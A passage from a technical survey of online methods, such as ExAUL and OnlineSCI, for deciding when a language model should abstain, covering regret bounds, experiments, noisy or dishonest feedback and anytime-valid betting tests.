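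A traditional remedy is to choose arms uniformly at random in some rounds, so that no arm's probability gets too small. According to Neu, the usual number of such rounds is at least on the order of √(KT) for K arms and T rounds in total. With 1,000 thresholds and 30,000 questions, √(KT) is about 5,500, and many of those random rounds would use thresholds that the system already had good reason to avoid.

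Exp3-IX adds a small constant γ to the probability before dividing. With ExAUL's γ of 0.0076, the recorded loss of nearly 1,000 falls to about 116. This makes the loss estimates too low on average, most of all for thresholds that the system rarely draws, so those thresholds keep more weight and the system tries them more often. Kocák, Neu and colleagues introduced this technique, called implicit exploration, in *Efficient learning by implicit exploration in bandit problems with side observations* (2014). Neu proved that it keeps regret low with high probability. In a simulation with ten arms and a million rounds, where the losses changed halfway through, Exp3-IX clearly outperformed a method with forced exploration and was much more robust to the change than Exp3.

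### Feedback unlocking

Exp3-IX on its own would learn slowly here because it uses each rating to update only one of 1,000 thresholds. But a rating reveals more than that. Suppose an answer scores 0.6, the system draws a threshold of 0.25 and releases the answer, and the user marks it wrong. Every threshold up to 0.6 would have released the same wrong answer, so the system knows the loss for all of them. Lee and colleagues call this feedback unlocking. For each threshold that would have made the same decision, ExAUL records

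$$\text{estimated loss}=\frac{\text{observed loss}}{\gamma+\text{total probability of the thresholds that agree}}$$

It records zero for the rest.

Consider one update with five thresholds, each starting with a probability of 20%. Let α be 10% and T be 100, so λ = 10, η = 0.127 and γ = 0.063.

1. The answer scores 0.6. The system draws τ = 0.25, releases the answer and learns that it was wrong. The loss is 10/11 = 0.91.
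2. The thresholds 0, 0.25 and 0.5 agree with this decision. Their total probability is 0.6, so the estimated loss for each is 0.91/(0.6 + 0.063) = 1.37.
3. The system multiplies their weights by exp(−0.127 × 1.37) = 0.84 and leaves the other two weights alone.
4. It rescales the weights so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

The last column shows the result of the same update without unlocking.

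| Threshold | Decision at a score of 0.6 | Before | After, with unlocking | After, without unlocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Accept | 20% | 18.6% | 21.5% |
| 0.25 (drawn) | Accept | 20% | 18.6% | 13.9% |
| 0.5 | Accept | 20% | 18.6% | 21.5% |
| 0.75 | Abstain | 20% | 22.1% | 21.5% |
| 1 | Abstain | 20% | 22.1% | 21.5% |

Without unlocking, the mistake makes the thresholds 0 and 0.5 more likely, even though they would have made it too.

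Suppose the next answer scores 0.3 and the system draws a threshold of 0.75, so it abstains. ExAUL assigns the abstention loss, 0.18 in this example, to the thresholds 0.5, 0.75 and 1. This raises the probability of drawing each of the two lowest thresholds from 18.6% to 19.0%. Repeated abstentions therefore make the system more lenient, while accepted mistakes make it stricter. An accepted correct answer has a loss of 0 and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

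ExAUL could learn more from each rating. An abstention incurs the same loss whether or not the withheld answer was right, so the system can always compute the loss of every threshold that would have abstained. After the wrong answer in the example, ExAUL could have recorded a loss of 0.18 for the thresholds 0.75 and 1, but it recorded zero. Its loss estimates are still correct on average, because it scales up the loss in rounds when the system abstains, but they are noisier than necessary.

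### How much unlocking helps

Neu also analyses bandits in which choosing one arm reveals the losses of some others. Apart from logarithmic factors, regret then grows with √(mT) instead of √(KT), where m is the size of the largest group of arms that reveal nothing about one another. The thresholds in ExAUL always split into two groups, those that would accept the answer and those that would abstain. Choosing any threshold reveals the losses of all the others in its group, so m is at most 2, however many thresholds there are.

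Lee and colleagues prove the corresponding result for ExAUL directly, because the split changes with each answer's score. Their regret bound grows with √(T ln|H|), where |H| is the number of thresholds, while the bound for Exp3-IX grows with √(T|H| ln|H|). For 1,000 thresholds, the extra factor √|H| is about 32. The table shows the bounds for 30,000 questions, and each bound holds with 95% probability.

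| Method | Losses it uses | Regret bound | Per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights | All thresholds (full feedback) | 534 | 0.018 |
| ExAUL | Thresholds that agree with the decision | 2,068 | 0.069 |
| Exp3-IX | The drawn threshold only | 46,156 | 1.54 |

The Exp3-IX bound is useless at this length because it exceeds 1 per question, the most any method can lose. ExAUL's bound grows at the same rate as the full-feedback bound but is nearly four times as large.

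### The size of the guarantee

Putting the regret bound into the lemma gives the main theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\frac{\text{excess}}{T}\le\frac{r}{\sqrt T}+\Big(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt T}\Big)\left[4\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|}{T}}+\Big(\frac1T+\sqrt{\frac{1}{T\ln|H|}}\Big)\ln\frac2\delta\right]$$

where r is the answer rate. For T = 30,000, |H| = 1,000 and δ = 5%, the right-hand side is between 0.069 and 0.075, depending on r. This is loose beside a target of α = 0.05. If the system answered every question, the target would allow 1,500 wrong answers, and the theorem would allow about 2,250 more. Selective risk could then be as high as 12.5%. For comparison, OnlineSCI's bound with a step size of 0.05 allows at most 21 extra mistakes, and it holds with certainty.

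Over 30,000 questions, ExAUL's regret bound is too loose to protect against needless abstention. A system that abstained on every question would have a total loss of only about 1,660, so its regret would be within the bound of 2,068 even if some threshold made no mistakes. In principle, the bound could offer this protection over a longer stream, but OnlineSCI lacks it.

The per-question bound shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/√T, so getting it down to 0.01 takes about 1.7 million questions. Using 100 thresholds instead of 1,000 lowers the bound by only about 13%, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of thresholds. The operator also has to choose T in advance, because λ depends on it.

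### When the system rarely answers

Dividing the theorem's limit by the answer rate gives a limit on selective risk, but this second limit becomes useless as the answer rate approaches zero. The table shows this for α = 5% and the same settings.

| Answer rate | Upper limit on selective risk |
|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 19.4% |
| 20% | 40.2% |
| 10% | 74.9% |
| Below 7.3% | None (the formula gives more than 100%) |

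This weakness can affect the system's actual results as well as the formula. Suppose the model gets every question wrong and every answer scores 0.5. At first, about half the thresholds would accept such an answer, so the system makes some mistakes before it learns to abstain. A rough calculation gives about 60 accepted answers in 30,000 questions. The excess is then only about 0.002 per question, far below the theorem's limit, but selective risk is 100%. Abstaining on every later question wouldn't lower it, because selective risk counts only accepted answers.

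But ExAUL never stops answering completely, because each abstention slightly lowers the weight of the thresholds that abstained. If the model in this example were repaired, ExAUL would eventually answer more often, whereas OnlineSCI would continue to abstain on every question. At these settings, ExAUL would need roughly 9,000 more questions before it accepted half of the answers.

In Lee and colleagues' experiments, selective risk exceeded low targets. On Natural Questions, GPT-5.4 gives the top score to so many wrong answers that only the threshold that always abstains can meet a target below 14.8%. ExAUL moved towards that threshold, and its selective risk then depended on the few answers it had accepted.

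### Experiments on stable streams

Lee and colleagues tested ExAUL with GPT-5.4 and Llama-3.1-8B, mostly using self-consistency scores and 1,000 thresholds. They compared ExAUL with Exp3-IX, which used the same loss but no unlocking, and with exponential weights, which received the judge model's verdict on every answer. The table shows selective risk, against a target of 20%, after 30,000 questions from Natural Questions.

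| Method | GPT-5.4 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 28.2% | 44.8% |
| Exp3-IX | 24.6% | 34.4% |
| ExAUL | 18.1% | 19.9% |
| Exponential weights, full feedback | 16.6% | 17.2% |

Unlocking makes a large practical difference. With both models, ExAUL met the target and Exp3-IX missed it. In longer tests, which repeated the datasets to make streams of 3 million questions, Exp3-IX controlled selective risk reliably only after a very large number of questions.

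No one could have predicted ExAUL's success from the theorem alone. If GPT-5.4 answered 70% of the questions, for example, the theorem would only guarantee a selective risk of at most 30.5%, which is higher than the model's error rate when it answers every question. The worst case the theorem allows for is evidently far from what happens on an ordinary stream.

The method also worked on individual claims within longer answers. GPT-5.4-nano wrote answers of three to five sentences to questions from the ASQA dataset, split them into claims and judged each claim. ExAUL then treated each claim as a separate round, using the model's P(True) for the claim as the score. With a target error rate of 30%, ExAUL released 31.8% of the claims, and 25.4% of those were wrong. Among all claims, 47.8% were wrong. Exp3-IX released more claims, but 35.6% of them were wrong. The test used only 3,528 claims,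 so the researchers ran them through the system five times to get a long enough stream. They also left out claims that the judge couldn't verify, which a real system would have to handle.

### Streams that change

Lee and colleagues tested changing streams by combining TriviaQA with the harder Natural Questions in three ways: switching once after 15,000 questions, alternating every 3,000 questions, or changing the mixture gradually. The target selective risk was 10%. When GPT-5.4 went from TriviaQA to Natural Questions, selective risk rose sharply under Exp3-IX, while ExAUL kept it under control. Switching between these datasets and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, gave similar results. ExAUL's selective risk stayed close to the target, and the system abstained more often once the medical questions began.

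The researchers also switched the confidence score from self-consistency to token probability halfway through some streams. Selective risk was not always below the target after 30,000 questions, but it moved closer to the target in streams of 180,000. In another test, they replaced the score with a random number half of the time. Selective risk on Natural Questions stayed near the 20% target, but abstentions increased. This agrees with the lemma, which doesn't require the scores to be informative.

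Unequal mixtures of the two datasets gave less favourable results. The table shows ExAUL's selective risk after 60,000 questions with a target of 10%. In the mixed streams, each question came from Natural Questions with a fixed probability. In the other streams, all the TriviaQA questions came before those from Natural Questions.

| Stream | Model | 20% Natural Questions | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
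| Mixed throughout | GPT-5.4 | 7.0% | 8.7% | 10.5% | 13.8% |
| Mixed throughout | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% | 9.3% | 10.8% | 13.0% |
| TriviaQA first | GPT-5.4 | 7.2% | 8.3% | 9.3% | 11.1% |
| TriviaQA first | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.4% | 9.4% | 10.7% | 12.4% |

Selective risk exceeded the target in seven of the eight cases in which Natural Questions made up most of the stream. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the questions rather than to a failure of the method. But a 10% target is supposed to hold for hard questions too, and these streams weren't even changing, since their mixture proportions were fixed. For GPT-5.4, part of the explanation may be that meeting the target required a threshold so strict that the model would abstain on nearly every question. The results don't contradict the theorem, whose upper bound on selective risk is at least 15.3% for a stream of this length.

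Selective risk within each dataset barely depended on the mixture, staying at about 16–21% on Natural Questions and 5–7% on TriviaQA. ExAUL draws its threshold without using the question, so it can be stricter on one dataset only through the scores.

This matters most when the harder questions come last. When TriviaQA came first and Natural Questions made up 60% of the stream, GPT-5.4 finished with an error rate of 9.3%, within the target. But in the second part of the stream, about one in five or six accepted answers was wrong. The error rate on TriviaQA had been low enough that the system could then exceed the target and still meet it over the whole stream. The single-switch tests can hide the same problem because they also measure the error rate from the start of the stream.

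### A simulated opponent and simulated conversations

In the adversarial test, GPT-5.4-mini chose the questions and GPT-5.4 answered them. GPT-5.4-mini was instructed to make the system release wrong answers and withhold right ones. It was given a list of candidate questions, the system's past decisions and how often each kind of failure had occurred, and it could ask for new candidates. It was told that the system adapted its threshold, but it had no access to the algorithm or the confidence scores.

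The opponent began by asking only hard questions, and ExAUL responded by abstaining more. The opponent then switched to a mixture of hard questions on which the model was overconfident and easy ones on which it was underconfident. ExAUL still kept selective risk below the 20% target over 15,000 questions. This is encouraging, but the opponent was much weaker than the theorem permits, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. An opponent who knew the scores and the current probabilities could do more damage. The target was also fairly lenient, since GPT-5.4 gets only 28% of Natural Questions wrong when it answers everything.

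The last test simulated conversations. GPT-5.4-mini played a user who asked questions about a passage of text and moved to a new passage when it was finished or had asked ten questions. The passages came from a pool of about 21,000 on topics such as science, history and celebrities. GPT-5.4 answered, and another copy of GPT-5.4-mini rated the answers. With a target of 10%, ExAUL's selective risk fell steadily to about 11% after 15,000 questions, compared with about 19% without abstention. For a stream of this length, the theorem's upper bound on selective risk is 20.7% even if the system answers every question, so the theorem couldn't have guaranteed any improvement over never abstaining.

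## Missing and mistaken feedback

OnlineSCI and ExAUL both assume that users rate every accepted answer promptly and truthfully. In practice, many users never rate answers, and some rate them late or wrongly. The table lists the main kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | What the system learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Whether each answer was right, released or not | A test set with known answers |
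| Accepted-only | Whether each released answer was right | Thumbs up or down from users |
| Withheld-only | Whether each withheld answer was right | An expert who takes over whenever the system abstains |
| Audited | Whether the answers in a random sample were right | Staff who check one withheld answer in ten |
| Delayed | The verdict, but only after more questions have arrived | A complaint a week later |
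| Wrong | A verdict that may be false | A user who doesn't notice a mistake |

Many papers use "bandit" for feedback that arrives only on accepted answers. In their work on prediction sets, Yang and colleagues use "semi-bandit" for richer feedback, where seeing the correct label also shows which other thresholds would have included it in the set.

Delay is the easiest of these problems to handle. Suppose OnlineSCI has a 10% target and a step size of 0.05, so it can make at most 21 mistakes beyond its allowance. If 100 accepted answers are always awaiting a verdict, all of them could be wrong before the threshold adjusts. Adding up the updates as before gives a limit of about 111 extra mistakes instead of 21. This limit still doesn't grow with the length of the stream, so the effect of the extra mistakes on selective risk fades.

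Missing ratings can cause a lasting bias in the measured error rate, because users may be more likely to rate wrong answers than right ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 accepted answers are wrong, and users rate 30% of the wrong answers but only 10% of the right ones. The system then receives 30 bad ratings and 90 good ones, an apparent error rate of 25% instead of 10%. If it learned only from rated answers and brought their error rate down to 10%, the true error rate among all accepted answers would be about 3.6%, and the system would withhold many right answers unnecessarily.

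### Why caution hides its own mistakes

When only accepted answers receive feedback, users' ratings of wrong answers push up a threshold that is too low, but the evidence for lowering one that is too high lies in answers that nobody saw. The online methods described earlier lower the threshold without direct evidence. They learn whether less confident answers are reliable by releasing some of them, which exposes users to any that are wrong.

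Releasing fewer withheld answers as tests reduces the number of mistakes users see but delays the discovery that a model has improved. Suppose a model gets every question wrong, and the system withholds all its answers except a random share p, which it releases as tests. Over 10,000 questions with p = 1%, users get about 100 wrong answers, and if someone repairs the model, the next test comes after 100 questions on average. With p = 0.1%, users get about 10 wrong answers, but the average wait grows to 1,000 questions. In both cases, the number of mistakes times the length of the wait is 10,000, the number of questions.

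### The price of exploring by abstaining

Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021), in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, prove a trade-off of this kind for the opposite type of feedback, where the learner sees the correct label only when it abstains. For example, a smart speaker can classify a request itself or abstain by sending it to an accurate but resource-intensive server. To explore, it has to abstain on requests it could have handled.

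The basic algorithm starts with N candidate rules, each specifying when to abstain and what to answer otherwise. If the remaining rules disagree about a request, then with probability p the algorithm abstains and discards every rule that would have given a wrong answer. Otherwise it follows a rule that answers. A rule is unlikely to make many more than 1/p mistakes before the algorithm discards it, because each mistake has probability p of being caught.

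Random checks add about pT abstentions over T requests, compared with the best rule that makes no mistakes. The number of mistakes is at most 9N ln(2N/δ)/p with high probability. Choosing p = √(N/T) makes both grow roughly with √T, even against an opponent who adapts. But the constants are large. With ten rules, a million requests and δ = 5%, the bound allows about 170,000 mistakes.

Gangrade and colleagues also show that no algorithm can do fundamentally better as T grows. The reasoning is clearest if the same request arrives T times and there are two rules, one that always abstains and one that always gives the same answer:

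1. In the first world, the answer is always right. The best rule never abstains, so each of the learner's abstentions is unnecessary. Suppose it makes K of them on average.
2. In the second world, the answer is wrong with probability g each time. The learner can notice this only if it abstains at a moment when the answer would have been wrong.
3. The chance that K abstentions reveal no error is (1 − g)^K, which is at least e^(−2gK) when g is at most ½. If they reveal none, the learner behaves exactly as in the first world and keeps answering.
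4. In the second world, it therefore makes at least g(e^(−2gK)T − K) mistakes on average.

An opponent can choose g to maximize this number. With 10,000 requests, a learner limited to 10 unnecessary abstentions in the first world must make at least 183 mistakes on average in the second. With 100 abstentions the minimum is about 18 mistakes, and with 1,000 it is 1.4. The product of mistakes and excess abstentions must grow at least in proportion to T, as long as the excess abstentions remain a small enough fraction of all requests.

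Gangrade and colleagues say it is unclear what their results imply for accepted-only feedback, which Cortes and colleagues had studied earlier. The comparison with an error-free rule also fits language models poorly. If some wrong answers get very high confidence scores, the only threshold that accepts no mistakes may be one that always abstains. In Gangrade and colleagues' experiments on photographs and gas-sensor readings, none of the 600 rules was error-free, so they had to discard rules less strictly, in a way their theory doesn't cover.

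### Auditing a random sample

An operator can avoid testing uncertain answers on users by paying someone to check them. In the calibration example with 1,000 questions, a threshold of 0.8 accepted 300 answers, 8 of them wrong, and another 120 answers scored between 0.7 and 0.8. Suppose staff check 12 of those 120, chosen at random. Each checked answer represents ten, so if one of the 12 is wrong, the estimated selective risk at a threshold of 0.7 is (8 + 10)/420, or 4.3%.

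The estimate is unbiased but noisy. The true figure in the example was 3.6%, but the estimate would be 1.9% with no errors among the 12 checked answers and 6.7% with two. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the answers in this band are wrong, staff would need to check 59 answers and find no errors. At 12 checks per 1,000 questions, that would take about 4,900 questions.

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) shows that random checks alone can support a guarantee for prediction sets. In each round, the system either outputs a set or asks for the correct label, and it never finds out whether a set it output was right. It asks in a randomly chosen fraction T^(−1/3) of the rounds. Each label reveals how every threshold would have performed in that round, and the system divides these results by the probability of asking to estimate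 each threshold's total, as in the audit example.

With 32 thresholds and a million rounds, the method uses about 10,000 labels, and its expected coverage falls short of the chosen level by at most 4.7 percentage points. With 30,000 rounds, it uses nearly 1,000 labels, and the shortfall is at most 15 points. This bound shrinks as 1/T^(1/3), where T is the number of rounds, more slowly than ExAUL's bound, which shrinks as 1/√T. Skalse and colleagues prove that a cleverer rule for when to request labels wouldn't improve the worst case. Their guarantee also holds only if the stream is fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover users who reword a question after seeing the system's response.

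One test of the method used a classifier that sorts prompts to a language model into one safe class and 13 kinds of risk. The classifier's accuracy fell from 79% to 59% on prompts reworded to evade it. The new method used about 5% of the labels, while adaptive conformal inference used all of them. For the same coverage, the new method needed somewhat larger prediction sets, but the gap was small given how few labels it used.

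### Two impossibility results

Accepted-only feedback clearly makes learning harder, and Kotte argues that it also rules out a strong guarantee. Proposition 8 of that paper has four premises:

1. The system learns whether an answer was right only if it released it.
2. The data can shift arbitrarily, so an opponent may decide whether each answer is right.
3. The system promises that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of wrong answers among those accepted so far never exceeds α at any time.
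4. The system has some chance of releasing an answer.

An opponent can force selective risk, the error rate among accepted answers, above the target α. The system must decide whether to release an answer before receiving feedback on whether it is right, and if the first accepted answer is wrong, selective risk is 100%. The opponent doesn't need to know when the system will answer, because a model that is always wrong has the same effect.

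The fourth premise is slightly too weak. It should require the system to answer with a probability greater than δ, because a system that answers with a probability of at most δ can meet its guarantee. More seriously, the proof never uses the first premise. The first accepted answer can be wrong under full feedback too, so the proposition doesn't show that accepted-only feedback is the obstacle. Kotte concludes that a positive guarantee requires full feedback, but the paper's full-feedback theorem limits a different quantity, the average expected error of all answers that score above a fixed threshold.

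Proposition I.1 of Humbert and colleagues covers error-rate guarantees that include a remainder. It assumes that any answer the system releases could be wrong and that the guarantee holds for every sequence. If the remainder shrinks to zero as accepted answers accumulate, the system must stop answering on some streams, as discussed for OnlineSCI. If the remainder instead shrinks with the number of questions, answered or not, no system that ever answers can meet the guarantee. Both results follow from considering the same opponent as before, who makes every accepted answer wrong.

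This result also holds under full feedback, because the proof gives the system every past label. Suppose the system must never exceed 21 mistakes beyond 10% of its accepted answers, and it has accepted 100 answers, 31 of them wrong. One more mistake would break the limit, so the guarantee prevents it from ever answering again. Better feedback can't end this kind of permanent silence, because even if staff reported that the last thousand withheld answers were all correct, the next one might be wrong.

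The long-run guarantees that do hold make weaker promises, as the table shows.

| Promise for every stream | Can a system keep it? | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Selective risk never exceeds α | Only by almost never answering | No useful answers |
| Selective risk is at most α plus a remainder that shrinks with accepted answers | Yes, as OnlineSCI does | The system must fall silent on some streams |
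| Selective risk is at most α plus a remainder that shrinks with questions | Only by never answering | No useful answers |
| The excess of wrong accepted answers, divided by all questions, is at most a remainder that shrinks with questions | Yes, as ExAUL does with high probability | Selective risk can be high if the system rarely answers |

Kotte's argument does not apply to OnlineSCI because OnlineSCI's bound does not limit the error rate at the first accepted answer. With a 10% target and a step size of 0.05, the bound is above 100% until the 24th accepted answer. The argument does not apply to ExAUL either, because the number of extra mistakes ExAUL is allowed grows with the number of questions. ExAUL can therefore wait through a bad period and then try again, which a system that has used up a fixed allowance cannot do.

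### How false ratings change the error rate

All of these guarantees control the share of accepted answers that someone rated wrong. Let R be the true selective risk and R′ the apparent one. Let a be the chance that a rater marks a wrong answer right, and b the chance that a rater marks a right answer wrong. The apparent errors are the wrong answers that the rater catches plus the right answers that the rater marks wrong:

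$$R'=(1-a)R+b(1-R),\qquad\text{so}\qquad R=\frac{R'-b}{1-a-b}$$

The second formula requires a + b < 1, which means the ratings are better than chance. If raters miss half of all mistakes and never mark a correct answer as wrong, a system that keeps R′ at 10% has a true selective risk of 20%.

The automatic judge that Lee and colleagues used agreed with human annotators on 91.69% of answers and disagreed on 8.31%. If the humans were right and the judge disagreed with them at the same rate on accepted answers, the true selective risk depends on what kind of mistakes the judge made. The table assumes an apparent selective risk of 10%.

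| The judge's mistakes | True selective risk |
|---|---|
| All are wrong answers marked right | 18.3% |
| Half are of each kind | 10.0% |
| All are right answers marked wrong | 1.7% |
| The judge misjudges 8.31% of right answers and 8.31% of wrong ones | 2.0% |

In the last row, the judge is equally likely to misjudge right and wrong answers, but most accepted answers are right, so nearly all of its mistakes are right answers marked wrong. An agreement rate alone therefore gives little information about the true selective risk. An operator needs to measure a and b separately on accepted answers.

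Rating right answers as wrong also limits how low an error target a system can meet. If a judge marks 8.31% of right answers wrong, even a perfect model has an apparent error rate of 8.31%. No threshold could then meet a 5% target, and OnlineSCI would eventually stop answering.

If a and b are known, the operator can aim for an apparent error rate of b + α(1 − a − b). For a true rate of 10% with a = 30% and b = 2%, the target is 8.8%. But a and b may change with the threshold. For example, the wrong answers that pass a strict threshold might be especially plausible, and so harder for raters to catch.

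In a finite stream, each wrong answer that a rater marks right raises the number of mistakes the system can make by one. If OnlineSCI can exceed its allowance by 21 recorded mistakes and raters overlook 40 others, the true excess can be 61. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) also measures the quality of feedback for prediction sets by the total number of false signals, and makes no assumption about when they occur or whether noise or an attacker caused them.

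### A certificate that depends on the checker

Feedback can be wrong even when checking seems objective. A text-to-SQL system, for example, turns a question into a query in the database language SQL. Researchers usually check the query by running it and comparing the result with that of a reference query, but a wrong query can return the same table by coincidence. If the people who earn over 50,000 in a small database are exactly those who work in sales, a query for high earners and a query for sales staff return the same names.

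Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, tested how much the choice of checker matters. They sampled 50 queries for each of 508 questions, grouped the queries that returned the same result, and used the size of the largest group as the confidence score. They then used conformal risk control to set a threshold for a joint error rate of 10%. One checker used the single database supplied with the benchmark, and a stricter one required the results to match on several databases.

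Thresholds set using the first checker's labels had a joint error rate 2.7 to 10.2 percentage points higher when measured with the stricter checker than with those labels. Two SQL experts, who couldn't see either checker's verdicts, then judged the answers of two of the four models. By their judgments, the systems calibrated for 10% had joint error rates of 20.0% and 17.2%, and selective risk was at least as high.

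The stricter checker also made mistakes. The experts judged only about 37% of the answers it rejected to be wrong, along with 17.7% and 15.1% of those it accepted. Its error rate was lower than the experts' figure for one model and higher for the other. Liu and colleagues estimate that 17.5% of the questions have faulty reference queries. Even so, calibrating and scoring with the stricter checker gave lower error rates by every measure, including the experts' labels.

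The checker also affected which confidence score looked best. In all 16 combinations of score and model, a score built by using one checker to group queries looked better when the same checker supplied the labels. A similar overlap occurred in Lee and colleagues' test on individual claims, where GPT-5.4-nano both wrote the answers and judged the claims in them, so it may have accepted some of its own errors as correct.

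### Dishonest raters

A rater who lies can push the threshold in either direction. Marking right answers wrong makes the system withhold more. In the earlier OnlineSCI example, nine such ratings in a row would silence the system permanently, just as nine real mistakes did. False ratings spread over time can also silence it. If just over 10% of all ratings come from people who mark every answer wrong, the apparent error rate stays above 10% however accurate the model is, and OnlineSCI eventually stops answering. ExAUL would also answer less and less, but it could recover slowly after the attack ended.

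The system becomes too lenient when raters mark wrong answers as right. If half of all ratings are "right" regardless of the answer and the other half are honest, a system with a 10% target can settle where the honest raters mark 20% of accepted answers wrong, so their selective risk is twice the target.

The attacker can achieve the same thing by asking many easy questions and truthfully rating the answers as right. Under OnlineSCI, 40 such ratings lower the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5, and other users then receive less reliable answers until about five mistakes raise it again. This breaks no guarantee, because the attacker's easy questions count towards selective risk like any others.

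ExAUL's theorem lets the opponent choose the feedback, so it technically covers users who lie. But it then limits the share of answers that users rate wrong, and lying users can make that share very different from the share that are actually wrong. In the adversarial test by Lee and colleagues, the opponent chose the questions but did not rate the answers, so ExAUL's success there is not evidence that it can withstand dishonest ratings.

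## Guarantees that hold at every moment of the stream

A confidence bound designed for a fixed sample size loses its guarantee if an operator keeps rechecking it and lowers the threshold as soon as the bound allows. Anytime-valid methods limit the total chance of failure across all dates to 5%. Most of them use an imaginary gambler who bets that a threshold is safe and is unlikely to get rich unless it is.

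### Why daily checks break a fixed-size bound

This failure can occur even though successive datasets overlap. When an operator goes from 100 accepted answers to 1,000, nine-tenths of the data are new, so whether the bound fails at 1,000 is nearly independent of whether it failed at 100. The same is true of each further tenfold increase.

Fixed-size bounds require the observed error rate to be below α by a margin that shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of labelled questions. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) proves that if the margin shrinks faster than √(ln ln n / n), as this one does, the true error rate exceeds α at some point with probability 1. But ln ln n grows slowly, from 1.5 at a hundred questions to 2.6 at a million, so a sufficient margin need not be much larger than that of a fixed-size bound.

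### Betting that a threshold is safe

The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. After each answer that scores at least τ, the operator multiplies the wealth by

$$1+\kappa(\alpha-\text{error})$$

where error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and κ is the size of the bet. A right answer raises the wealth slightly, and a wrong one lowers it a lot. The operator can change κ at any time, as long as they choose it before seeing the verdict and keep it between 0 and 1/(1 − α), so that wealth never becomes negative. The threshold passes when wealth reaches 1/δ.

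The proof that an unsafe threshold rarely passes has four steps:

1. If τ is unsafe, each answer has a chance p ≥ α of being wrong, given everything seen so far. The expected multiplier is 1 + κ(α − p), which is at most 1, so expected wealth never rises above 1.
2. Let the gambler stop betting as soon as wealth reaches 1/δ. Stopping is the same as setting κ to 0, so expected wealth is still at most 1.
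3. If P is the probability of ever reaching 1/δ, expected wealth eventually gets at least as high as P × 1/δ, because wealth is never negative.
4. Therefore P/δ ≤ 1, which means that P ≤ δ.

This result, Ville's inequality (1939), holds at every moment of the stream at once, so the operator can check after every answer. A process that can't be expected to grow if the hypothesis being tested is true is called an e-process. Its value at any moment is an e-value, like those SCoRE computes once for a batch.

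With α = 10% and δ = 5%, wealth has to reach 20. For a bet of κ = 0.5, each right answer multiplies wealth by 1.05 and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.55, so reaching 20 takes 62 right answers in a row. With one mistake along the way, it takes 74 right answers. The table compares four bets, and its last column shows the error rate below which wealth tends to grow.

| Bet κ | Right answer | Wrong answer | Consecutive right answers needed | Wealth grows below |
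|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | × 1.01 | × 0.91 | 302 | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | × 1.05 | × 0.55 | 62 | 7.5% |
| 1 | × 1.10 | × 0.10 | 32 | 4.0% |
| 1.11 (the maximum) | × 1.11 | × 0 | 29 | 0% |

The largest bet needs 29 right answers, the same number as the Clopper–Pearson bound for a fixed sample, but the first mistake reduces wealth to zero and it can never recover. With a bet of 0.5, a threshold with an error rate of 8% would probably never pass, even though it is safe, because wealth would shrink over time.

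If the true error rate is p, the best constant bet is (α − p)/(α(1 − α)). With that bet, a threshold passes after roughly 180 answers if p is 5%, 1,260 if it is 8%, and 5,200 if it is 9%. Halving the distance to the target makes the wait about four times as long. Khosravi and Huo (2026) prove in *Conformal Selective Acting* that no other test can shorten this wait by more than a constant factor. The operator doesn't know p, so practical methods set each bet from the error rate observed so far.

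Betting also helps with small calibration sets of fixed size. Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, using 10% of each dataset for calibration. A betting test found a usable threshold in 4.2% of cases, compared with 1.1% for Hoeffding's inequality.

### From wealth to an abstention rule

To turn this test into an abstention rule, the operator keeps a separate wealth for each candidate threshold. A verdict on an answer that scored 0.75 updates the wealth of every threshold up to 0.75. The system answers a question when its answer scores at least the lowest threshold that has passed the test. If no threshold has passed, the system abstains on every question.

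As with CIC, the operator has to divide δ among the K thresholds, so the wealth for each one has to reach K/δ instead of 1/δ. For 15 thresholds and δ = 5%, the required wealth rises from 20 to 300, which roughly doubles the wait.

The calibration example with 1,000 questions and a 5% target shows the downside of this guarantee. The last column of the table gives the gambler's final wealth, assuming evenly spread mistakes and the best constant bet in hindsight.

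| τ | Accepted | Wrong | Fixed-size 95% bound | Final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 2 | 3.1% | 141 |
| 0.8 | 300 | 8 | 4.8% | 7.8 |
| 0.7 | 420 | 15 | 5.4% | 2.7 |
| 0.6 | 600 | 20 | 4.8% | 7.2 |

With four thresholds, wealth has to reach 80 for a threshold to pass. Only 0.9 passes, so the system answers 20% of questions. COIN could use 0.8 and answer 30%, but only because it checks once. If the error rate at 0.8 stayed the same, 0.8 would pass after about 2,100 questions.

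A more serious limitation is that the rule needs verdicts on withheld answers. At the start no threshold has passed, so the system releases nothing, and under accepted-only feedback it would never receive a verdict. An operator could start from a threshold that passed on a calibration set, but as Khosravi and Huo point out, the system would then be stuck there because it would get no evidence about more lenient thresholds.

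### Buying some of the labels

Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, reduce the number of verdicts needed. For each question, their method requests the verdict with some probability q and weights any mistake it finds by 1/q. Their guarantee covers the average risk over all questions, which is the joint error rate if an abstention counts as no error.

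Suppose q is 10%, the target is 10% and δ is 5%. Each mistake the operator finds now counts as ten, so the bets have to be smaller. With κ = 0.05, finding a mistake roughly halves the wealth, and each question without a found mistake multiplies it by 1.005, whether or not it was labelled. Wealth reaches 20 after 601 questions in which the operator finds no mistakes, which takes about 60 labels. Labelling every question with κ = 0.5 takes 62 labels, so random labelling needs about the same number of labels but ten times as many questions.

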